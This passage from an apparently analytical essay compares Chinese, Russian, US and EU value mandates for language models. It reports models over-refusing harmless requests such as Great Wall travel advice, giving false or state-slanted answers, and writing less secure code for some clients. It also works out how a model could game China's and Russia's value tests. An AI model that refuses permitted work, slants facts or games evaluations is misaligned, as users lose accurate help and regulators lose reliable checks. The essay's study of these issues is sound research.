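| Must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The generated-content bank needs at least 50 questions for each socialist-values and discrimination risk, and at least 20 for each of the other 14:

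$$8 \times 50 + 9 \times 50 + 14 \times 20 = 1{,}130$$

The bank must hold 2,000 questions. The rules set the subjects of 1,130 of them, including 400 on socialist values, and the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. If none of those 870 concern socialist values, the 400 make up a fifth of the bank, and a random test of 1,000 questions will include about 200 of them.

The 90 percent pass mark allows 100 failures anywhere in the test. A model could fail half of the questions on socialist values and still pass if it got everything else right. The minimum for the three items that protect the political order is only 150 questions in the bank, or about 75 in the test. A model could fail all of these and still pass if it failed no more than about 25 others.

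The scoring rules in section B.2.2.2 don't close this gap directly, because they set no minimum for any single risk. But they require the model to pass all the tests, and the refusal test is much harder to get around. The must-refuse bank of 500 questions needs at least 20 on each of the three political items, or 60 in total, so a test of 300 would contain about 36. A model may fail to refuse only 15 questions in the whole test, so one that answered all 36 would fail.

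The refusal test still leaves one narrow gap. A single item, such as the one that includes the national image, would contribute about 12 questions. A model could answer all 12 instead of refusing and still pass if it made no more than three other mistakes.

In practice, companies probably don't use this leeway. The numbers are minimums, companies can't be sure what a regulator will ask, and both appendices, including the one with the scoring, are only "for reference". The regulator's audits also focus heavily on politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote. A company that failed every question about the political order would be taking a serious risk, however high its average score. Still, other states can easily copy a numerical test, and Russia is planning its own values benchmark.

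The must-not-refuse bank may explain more about how Chinese models behave than the other banks do, though it gets less attention. It must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning Chinese politics would risk failing the test, so companies need models that can answer many political questions without producing content that falls under any of the 31 risks.

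The simplest way to do that is to give the official account. The standard's provisions on accuracy also point toward this, since they call for answers that conform better to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". On political questions, the mainstream view that a Chinese company can safely use is usually the government's.

### Filing and enforcement

According to the regulator's figures in Pan and Xu, 238 generative AI services completed the required security assessment and algorithm filing in 2024. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from, what rules its annotators followed and how its algorithm works. If it breaks the rules, the authorities can penalise it under existing cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem.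 If it refuses, they can suspend the service.

The regulator's 2025 campaign, "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology", ran from April to July. Officials afterwards reported improvements, such as stricter data collection at the developer Baichuan and more accurate blocking at the security company 360, but gave no measurements from before and after. The reports do show that officials press companies to change both their data and their filters.

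It is harder to tell how strictly the authorities enforce the standard's finer details. The editors of its English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the more demanding measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Some of the standard's checks are optional, including the one on whether annotation rules cover all 31 risks.

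Regulators have started to write rules for particular kinds of AI. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with the user, such as AI companions. The draft would require developers to use training data that fits core socialist values and reflects traditional Chinese culture. These values could matter more in a companion that someone talks to every evening than in a chatbot they occasionally ask about history.

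Users also help enforce the rules. Providers must accept complaints from the public, and Article 18 of the Measures gives users the right to report a service that breaks the rules. Under the standard, staff who monitor the service also track national policy and analyse complaints. But this feedback mainly helps the state apply its existing rules. A company must take seriously a user's complaint that a model was too critical of the government, but someone who thinks the rules themselves are wrong has no comparable channel. Companies are also expected to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. In a patchwork, people who dissent need to be able to change the values, but under this procedure their dissent can lead to suspension.

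### Refusals, omissions and false answers

A Chinese company can comply by having its model refuse a question, leave the sensitive part out of its answer, or state the government's position as fact. Only a refusal makes it obvious to the user that something is missing.

Pan and Xu's study, the source of the refusal rates given earlier, covers all three to some extent. Pan and Xu wrote their 145 questions in June 2023, the month before the final Measures came out. They based them on events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They generally put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations, so a few odd answers are unlikely to have produced the results.

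Baichuan's model refused most often in Chinese and ChatGLM least often, with DeepSeek (about 36 percent) and Baidu's Ernie Bot (32 percent) in between. ChatGLM was the only one of the four whose tested version predated the Measures. Its lower refusal rate is consistent with the Measures having increased censorship, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain its openness.

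Some refusals go well beyond what the rules seem to require. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A cautious filter or a cautiously trained model will make mistakes like this, and the standard's limit on unnecessary refusals gives companies a reason to reduce them.

An answer can also misinform readers by omission, without saying anything false, and this is harder to measure. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average even with refusals excluded, though length alone is weak evidence of omission. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and instead wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

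Other answers were wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another questioned whether the activist Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, because no official Chinese information described him as one. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models in this part of the study.

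However, the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, well within the range of the foreign models. Baichuan's rate may be low partly because it refused many questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong. A model can also invent a biography because it has no information about the person, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that some of the inaccurate answers may come from such gaps. The evidence for state influence is therefore stronger for refusals than for false answers.

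### Models that argue the government's case

In September 2025, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The percentages behind that ratio are fairly low. The test had 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

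CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these figures with those from September because it had changed the questions.

CAISI is also not a neutral party. Its announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the US commerce secretary, who described the evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. The tests may still be sound, but they cover only one government's narratives, so they can't show whether American models repeat Washington's positions just as readily. More recent CAISI evaluations do not settle how things have changed since. CAISI (2026) tested the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment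 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concentrated on capabilities, security and safeguards.

NewsGuard, a private company that rates the reliability of news sources, found the same tendency. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, report that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60 percent of the time when asked about false claims that Beijing promotes. The comparison with Western chatbots is weak because, as The Decoder noted, NewsGuard tested them on only two of the ten claims. The audit also treats "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim. This is better described as one side's position in a dispute about Taiwan's status, and a model that states it as settled fact is taking that side.

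All of these models are now old. The best recent evidence is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the AI testing company Vals AI. Ozerov asked current models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. He scored each answer from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean", which covers agreement with official positions, a favourable picture of the government, and support for government authority. The scale measures slant rather than accuracy, so an answer can score above zero without being false.

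DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead. The standard's two refusal tests would encourage this behaviour, since a model can fail by refusing too few questions or too many. But the timing doesn't prove a connection. Ozerov's questions were different from Pan and Xu's, and the authorities had published an earlier technical document on the same subject in February 2024. China Media Project (2025) had also described the change before the standard took effect. DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May 2025, was the company's most strictly controlled release up to then, and it consistently answered sensitive questions with the government's standard phrases.

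Chinese models don't all follow the government's positions equally closely. When Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said the violations were extensively documented by the United Nations, journalists and others, which shows that the mandate doesn't work perfectly. Non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives, and most models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, possibly because their training data also includes Chinese state media, an effect Fortune (2026) has described.

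In September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published another large test, covering 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. What counts as balanced depends partly on the tester, but a range this wide suggests that Chinese companies have considerable freedom in how they comply.

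### What stays in downloaded weights

Downloaded weights don't include a company's filters, but the Chinese standard makes it hard for a company to rely on filters alone. The standard's 90 percent pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. To pass, a company has to build most of the required behaviour into the weights.

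Tests of downloaded models support this. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on the 113 politically sensitive questions in Pan and Xu's set of 145, asked in Chinese. It classed 98 of the answers (87 percent) as censored. After the company changed some of the model's weights, the number fell to 4. The figures appear in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, which found no independent replication.

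The exact numbers call for caution because Interpretic publishes the modified model and benefits from a large difference. Another language model judged the answers, and Interpretic did not disclose which model it used or whether a person had checked the judgments. An answer with more substance can also be wrong. But a second company, Hirundo, found a similar drop with its own 500 questions and a different Qwen model. After further training, the share of answers that were censored, slanted or propagandistic fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent. Hirundo sells this kind of correction, so it also has a conflict of interest. Either result would be unlikely if the censorship were only in a filter on Alibaba's servers.

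Hirundo also asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same small web application for different clients, changing only the client's name in the instructions. Attackers could break into 70 percent of the applications written for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of those written for a Chinese one. Article 4 does not require insecure code, and Hirundo could not tell whether anyone had caused the difference deliberately. It tested only one model and chose the task with the clearest gap out of 11, so for now the result is little more than a reason to run more tests.

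The language a foreign user writes in affects a lot how much of the trained behaviour they see. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated far fewer talking points in English than in Chinese, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. The anoni.net report cites a similar pattern in an older generation of Qwen models, which censored most thoroughly in Chinese, also censored in English, and were less consistent in Finnish. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, however, reports that across more than 100 prompts, DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen gave answers in English, French and Japanese that were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. If the 100-plus prompts went to the companies' own chatbots, filters could also have made the answers more similar across languages.

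Context changes the answers as well. Ozerov told models they were working inside a company in a particular country. Chinese models generally leaned less towards China when the company was in the United States. They also tended to refuse less and endorse fewer official positions when they ran inside software for coding agents. The weights evidently contain more than one way of answering the same question.

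This makes the remaining slant easy to miss. A developer in Madrid who checks a Chinese model with a few political questions in Spanish may see nothing wrong. The same model might answer a Chinese-speaking customer differently, or use the official Chinese term for Taiwan in a routine document. Ozerov found such wording in some ordinary tasks, including in images from a recent OpenAI model.

This could affect many people. Qwen models have had more than 3 billion downloads, and companies such as Airbnb and Uber use them, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026). Foreign developers can retrain the models, and some have reduced the slant considerably, but Ozerov found that it could still appear in some retrained versions.

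## Value requirements in Russia, the United States and elsewhere

A Chinese company must pass the regulator's checks before it can offer the public a chatbot, so it has little choice but to follow the rules on socialist values. Few other governments have that much leverage over developers, and they don't all want the same thing from a model. Their value mandates can be sorted by what they require of a model's answers and what the developer loses if the answers don't comply.

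National mandates differ in what they require and how they take effect. A mandate can require a model to uphold named values, avoid listed content, stay neutral or respect people's rights. China's mandate names values and also lists content to avoid. A mandate can take effect as a licence to serve the public, a status that brings benefits, or a condition of government purchase. If a company's new model fails the relevant test in China, the company can't launch it. In Russia, the company can launch the model, but without a status that would bring state support. In the United States, it can still sell the model to anyone except federal agencies.

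| | What the answers must do | What a developer loses by failing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Uphold socialist values and avoid listed content | Permission to serve the public | In force |
| Russia | Conform to Russian law and traditional values | A status with benefits and, for some uses, an exclusive market | Law in force, test still a draft |
| United States | Be truthful and politically neutral | Federal contracts | In force |
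| European Union | Respect fundamental rights, mainly through the developer's own risk management | Access to the EU market, or a fine | Applies in stages |

### Russia's two statuses

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first law on large AI models on 26 July 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 September. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had passed the bill in all three readings in two days, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI*. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, describe the government's original draft from March, which tried to cover the whole field, including individual rights and intellectual property. Lawyers, businesses and even government-related organisations criticised it heavily, and a narrower bill replaced it in June. The law firm Denuo, in *State Duma adopts draft law on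 regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the result a framework that mainly gives developers an incentive.

The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, which is a low threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples, alongside the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT. The law creates two statuses, "sovereign" and "national", that a Russian developer can apply for, and it bans none of these models.

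The legal status "sovereign" is narrower than the general idea of a sovereign model, because a Russian developer must have produced every component. A national model may include foreign components under an open licence, which matters because several Russian products start from Chinese base models. According to Meduza, an industry source told the Russian outlet RBC in June that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereign status and Yandex's met those for national status. The ministry for digital development has since proposed a further condition for national models. According to the news agency Prime (2026), the developer would have to control the model's essential characteristics itself and be free to retrain it, even if retraining changed what the model does.

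For either status, Russian owners must hold at least half of the developer, and the model must process queries and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. These rules do not govern the model's answers on subjects such as marriage or Crimea. The remaining condition, the value mandate, is an assessment of whether the model conforms to Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

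### How Russia would test for values

Putin listed these values in a November 2022 decree. They include life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, mercy, collectivism, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Kuteynikov and Popovets report a plan to turn the list, with industry's help, into a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

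Turning the decree's values into reference answers will take a lot of interpretation. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a well-paid job abroad or stay near her elderly parents. A model that follows "a strong family" and "the priority of the spiritual over the material" should probably nudge her to stay, while one that follows "human rights and freedoms" should help her think the decision through and leave it to her. The decree lists all three values without ranking them, so the people who write the reference answers will do the ranking.

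As of 30 November 2026, the government had not adopted the rules for the assessment, which were a draft open for public comment with a planned start on 1 March 2027. According to the independent channel TV Rain (2026), which found the draft on the government's website, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would do the testing, with funding from the federal budget. A developer would disclose its model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model's programming interface. The institute would then compare the model's answers with reference data, partly using other AI models as judges.

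A developer whose model passes would apply to the ministry. According to the trade publication Sostav (2026), the ministry would then check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval, a government commission would make the final decision, and the model would go into a public register. Under the August plan, which Kuteynikov and Popovets described citing the newspaper Vedomosti, several accredited laboratories would also have tried to get around a model's safeguards, and the ministry would have made the final decision. The draft now replaces the choice of laboratories with a single state institute and moves the decision from the ministry up to the government.

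The ministry calls the institute independent. It is presumably independent of the developers, but a state academy working at the state's expense is not an obvious check on how the state interprets the values. Using AI judges doesn't remove that problem, because someone still has to decide what they reward.

The draft would require the institute to publish its test tasks, which it could update at most once a year. A developer could train its model on last year's questions and do well without changing much else, so the test would be easier to game than one with secret questions. But publication would also let a Russian journalist, or anyone abroad, see what the state counts as a good answer about the family or the war. Outsiders can't see the question banks that Chinese companies build for their regulator's tests.

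### How voluntary the Russian test is

The test is voluntary, according to BFM.ru (2026), which also drew on Vedomosti, and a positive result opens the way to state support and government purchasing. A startup that sells an AI tutor to private customers could skip it.

From 1 March 2027, however, the government can specify cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The explanatory note to the bill mentions state information systems, and the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko mentioned important critical infrastructure sites in June, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list could be broader.

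The change would come slowly because an information system that already uses another model on 1 March 2027 is exempt until September 2032, as long as it keeps its data in Russia. A regional government that installs an unapproved open-weight model on its own servers in January 2027 could therefore run it for more than five years.

The largest developers probably can't wait that long. Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS lead Russian model development, and Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. That makes it hard for them to refuse a voluntary test that the government cares about. The law thus puts the most pressure on the Russian companies whose models are most likely to reach large numbers of Russians, without requiring a licence like China's.

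### The government's reasons

The explanatory note gives mostly economic and security reasons, which Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) lists as faster development of large models, technological independence, better public administration, an innovative economy, and the safety of individuals, society and the state. None of these obviously requires testing a model's morals. Grigorenko came closer to explaining the test when he said it was important "to give Russian AI its own color".

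Putin argued that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests those values to other people, and that Russia should therefore control the behaviour of its own models, TV Rain reported. His premise is at least half right, because developers do leave their values in models and users often can't see them. But his argument also depends on whether a model's slant changes what people believe, which is a separate question.

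Anna Varfolomeeva, a communications analyst, offers a more ambitious reading in Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026). She traces the policy to the Moscow protests of 2011, after which, in her account, the Kremlin came to see Western values as a means of bringing down governments. Russia's 2014 military doctrine treated information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a military threat. In 2023, officers writing in the defence ministry's main journal said shared values are what allow a society to mobilise in a crisis. In 2024 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said that GigaChat and ChatGPT had different understandings of good and evil.

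This explains the rhetoric well but fits the final law less well, because Varfolomeeva was writing in May about the March draft, which she describes as a proposal to restrict foreign systems such as ChatGPT. That draft also had a category of "trusted" models with even stricter requirements, which the final law does not have. The law would be an odd choice if its main aim were to keep foreign values away from ordinary Russians, since it leaves private use of foreign models alone and starts with government systems, which officials are more likely to use for routine work than for personal advice. Varfolomeeva leaves open whether Russian policy follows a central plan or whether separate institutions have absorbed the same doctrine. The law as passed looks more like the latter, with a values clause attached to what is otherwise industrial policy.

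### The American purchasing rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the AI models that the US government buys. He told the audience that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is more measured and allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admitting uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means being "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas.

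The order gives three examples of past failures. One model, asked for pictures of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, changed their race or sex. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a historical error that a rule on accuracy alone would catch. The second is unequal treatment. Only the third is purely a moral judgement. It is absurd in this case, but many people would disagree about where such judgements become absurd in less extreme cases.

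Vought turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Every new contract for a language model must include the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has found, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model.

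The guidance has some sizeable exceptions. It doesn't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. It doesn't cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own paperwork. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence, though they should check such models before using them. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

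The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* 2026-05 (2026) sets out a contract clause, in use since May 2026, under which a model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The vendor must test for bias, repeat the evaluation every year, and fix problems at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment, switch off parts of the system or end the contract. The clause applies only where AI is a main part of what the department is buying, and it excludes management and operating contracts, the type under which contractors run most of the national laboratories.

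One sensible test in the clause, which anyone can run, uses *prompt pairs*, two requests that differ only in political direction. A tester might ask for a short speech in favour of a tax cut and then for one against it. If the model writes the first with enthusiasm but fills the second with warnings, or refuses either request, it has probably failed.

However, the vendor runs most of these tests itself. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Energy Department can check some of the tests, because its clause requires the vendor to hand over its methods and results on request, and its guidance also provides for independent testing. The American system still leaves much more of the checking to companies than Russia's plan, which would give a state institute unlimited access to each model.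 This makes the American system less intrusive, but also makes its requirements easier to meet in form only.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing programmes for the rest of the government, has had more trouble settling its terms. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as those developed and produced in the United States. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the revision that followed industry protests in June. Contractors would now have to maximise their use of American-controlled models, and the clause would apply only where a model processes government data. The revision kept the neutrality requirement. It was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common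 Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

### Is required neutrality a value mandate?

The order is a value requirement under the definition used so far, because its contract terms tell developers which viewpoints a model must not favour. Meeting that definition does little to settle critics' stronger claim that the government has taken a side and presented it as neutral.

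Their best evidence is the order's description of "diversity, equity, and inclusion", the one dogma it names, which includes the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Everything on that list comes from the left, and the order has no matching list from the right. If a Labor Department official asked a model why average wages differ between two racial groups, an even-handed answer would cover education, occupation, region, family structure, and past and present discrimination, and would probably mention that some researchers attribute part of the gap to systemic racism. Under a strict reading of the order, mentioning systemic racism could count against the model, even though leaving it out would make the answer less complete and less neutral.

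Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* places this in a longer pattern. President Biden's order on AI had warned that irresponsibly deployed AI systems could intensify existing inequities, and had called for accountability against unlawful discrimination, particularly in government. Trump described that focus as toxic ideology. If each administration can write its own concern into federal purchasing and call the other's concern ideology, "neutral" will tend to mean whatever the current government finds unobjectionable. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* raises a more practical concern, asking how anyone is supposed to define "ideological dogmas" or "ideological judgments". A contractor would need to know that before signing.

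Defenders of the order can fairly reply that officials have largely dropped its list while turning the order into contract terms. When Vought restated the neutrality principle, he left out the words "such as DEI". The Energy Department's clause protects every party and viewpoint, and the GSA removed its reference to diversity, equity and inclusion when it revised its draft. A vendor mostly has to worry about the contract it signs, and these contracts would forbid a right-wing slant as much as a left-wing one. But the order remains in force, and officials who decide whether a model is biased may well read the contract with the order in mind.

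The order can also be read as partly a rule about honesty. It forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and it tells the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing details such as the system prompt. On that reading, a company could sell the government a model with openly stated political commitments. The Energy Department's clause is stricter because it requires neutral defaults and makes no exception for a disclosed slant.

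The strongest reply seems to be that the order applies only to models the government uses. A government has to choose its staff's tools, and most democracies expect civil servants to keep party politics out of their work. They can reasonably expect the same of a model that drafts an agency's letters to citizens. The order also includes a statement that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace. Trump did encourage all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, but this was not a contractual requirement. A developer can also meet much of the requirement with a separate system prompt for federal customers, which costs little, so the rule need not change what the public gets.

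Neutrality is a value mandate, but a comparatively modest one when the text treats all viewpoints alike and the state applies it only to its own purchases. It requires a model to leave judgements to the user, whereas China's and Russia's mandates require particular judgements. Deciding when a question is open remains difficult. The truthful answer to who won the 2020 presidential election is Joe Biden, but that answer disadvantages a viewpoint held by many Americans, including the president who signed the order. The Energy Department's clause requires both truthfulness and neutrality without specifying which takes priority. Any sensible reader would put the facts first, but the clause leaves its interpretation to officials who work for a president on one side of the dispute.

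### When a developer has limits of its own

The federal government's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is harder to classify. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

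The neutrality rules don't decide this case. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are not partisan or ideological positions, and the budget office's guidance exempts national security systems anyway. A value mandate concerns what a model's answers express or avoid, so whether the government's demand counts as one depends largely on where the developer puts its limit on these uses. If the limit is only in the contract, Claude would help an analyst search through Americans' messages, and Anthropic's lawyers would object afterwards. Removing that limit would not change the model. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse such a request, the refusal expresses a value, and a government that insists on a model without it is making a demand about values.

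The assurances Anthropic sought concerned what the government would do with Claude, so the dispute is closer to the contractual version. The designation also doesn't order the company to retrain anything, so strictly speaking it is not a value mandate. But it does penalize a developer for its values, which gives developers that want to avoid the same treatment a reason to build models that refuse fewer requests.

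The court's reasoning matters more for value mandates than the supply chain risk label does. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models, which every developer has, was a security risk. Putin similarly argues that whoever trains a foreign model can steer the people who depend on it. The American court accepted a version of this argument about an American company.

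The government has a reasonable case that elected officials and the law, rather than a company's executives, should decide what the military may do, and that an army can't depend on a tool its supplier might change or withhold during an operation. But a government with these concerns can buy from another supplier. Calling Anthropic a security risk goes further, because the label can also scare off other customers who work with the military. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now, and the appeals ruling still stood as of mid-November.

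The same argument arose on a smaller scale over civilian purchasing. The GSA released its March draft after what Hayes, Shirley and Timm (2026) call the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", leaving little room for a developer's own limits. After the industry protests, the GSA confined the licence to the purposes set out in each contract, so a developer could still negotiate about uses, at least with agencies that buy on those terms.

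### Rights in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most difficult rule to classify, because it is openly about values but rarely about opinions. Its first article aims to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy and the rule of law. That aim doesn't make the whole Act a value mandate, since by that standard most laws would be one, including speed limits, which rest on a view about the value of human life. The better test is the one used earlier for the leader's record, which compares two models that differ only in what they express and checks whether one of them fails.

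A general-purpose model that favors open borders and one that is skeptical of them would usually both pass. Their developers have to document the models and have a copyright policy, and developers of very large models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties requires a particular answer about immigration.

The European thresholds also leave out many models that Russia's law covers. Kuteynikov and Popovets contrast Russia's limit of 1 billion parameters with the European Commission's guidelines, which use the amount of computation spent on training. The guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and above 10²⁵ they presume systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation *C* at about six operations for each parameter *N* and each word fragment *D* in the training text. For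 a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion fragments, that gives

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times 10^{9} \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 1.2 \times 10^{22}$$

This is about an eighth of the lower European figure. Such a model could run on a laptop and would fall below the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, but its developer could still apply for a Russian status and face the values assessment.

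The Act's rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, do mandate a value, namely equal treatment. Software that ranks job applicants is in this group, and its developer must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. If a model ranks women lower because they have small children, its rankings reflect a view about who should work, and the Act requires the developer to find and correct that bias. However, these rules govern how a system treats people, and the same company is still free to sell a chatbot that defends traditional families at length.

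The EU could drift further toward value requirements through the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on "society as a whole". The Act's introductory recitals also mention the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A regulator with a political purpose could argue that a popular model's hostility to migrants is a risk to society and press the developer to reduce it. That would be a mandate on viewpoints, imposed without any change to the Act's text. However, the recitals are not binding and a developer could challenge such a decision in court, so this is a possibility to watch rather than how the Act works.

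The European and American rules could also conflict over a single model. Both oppose discrimination by race or sex, but the American order counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of the ideology it is meant to keep out of federal AI. Correcting a skewed model for Europe may look very much like such manipulation. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask vendors about changes they made to satisfy foreign regulators, so the correction could appear in the paperwork for a federal contract. The developer could then keep two versions, or persuade an American official that the correction had made the model more accurate.

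## What makes a language model sovereign

Value mandates apply to models that companies have built or want to sell. A government can also pay for its own model, which it will usually call sovereign. In practice, the word covers four kinds of control, and a country can have any one of them without the others.

### Four kinds of control

*Ownership and hosting* determine who can read the users' questions and who can switch the model off. Suppose a health ministry downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on its own servers. Alibaba can't see what the doctors ask and can't withdraw the model, so the ministry has almost complete control over both. But Alibaba chose the training text, pretrained the model and decided which answers to reward.

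*Training data and language* are a separate matter. AI Singapore, a national programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. Its engineers chose the Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese text for the latest version, but they started from a model that the American chipmaker Nvidia had pretrained.

A country controls the *base model* if its own engineers did the pretraining. *Fanar* (2025), the technical report on Qatar's first sovereign AI platform, describes how a university institute there trained a small model, Fanar Star, from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens (words or word fragments). A team can pretrain a model without writing down how it should answer questions about values, such as one about marriage.

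The *written values* are the document or instructions that specify which answers to reward in post-training. A government can influence these without controlling anything else. If the report about the United Arab Emirates is right, the local ChatGPT would follow a political line that suits the monarchy, while OpenAI would keep the weights.

The kind of sovereignty a government needs depends on what it is worried about. If it fears that a foreign supplier will cut off access, it needs to own and host the model. If models write its language badly, it needs better training data. Neither does much to change a model's assessment of a leader's record, unless the new data includes text about that leader.

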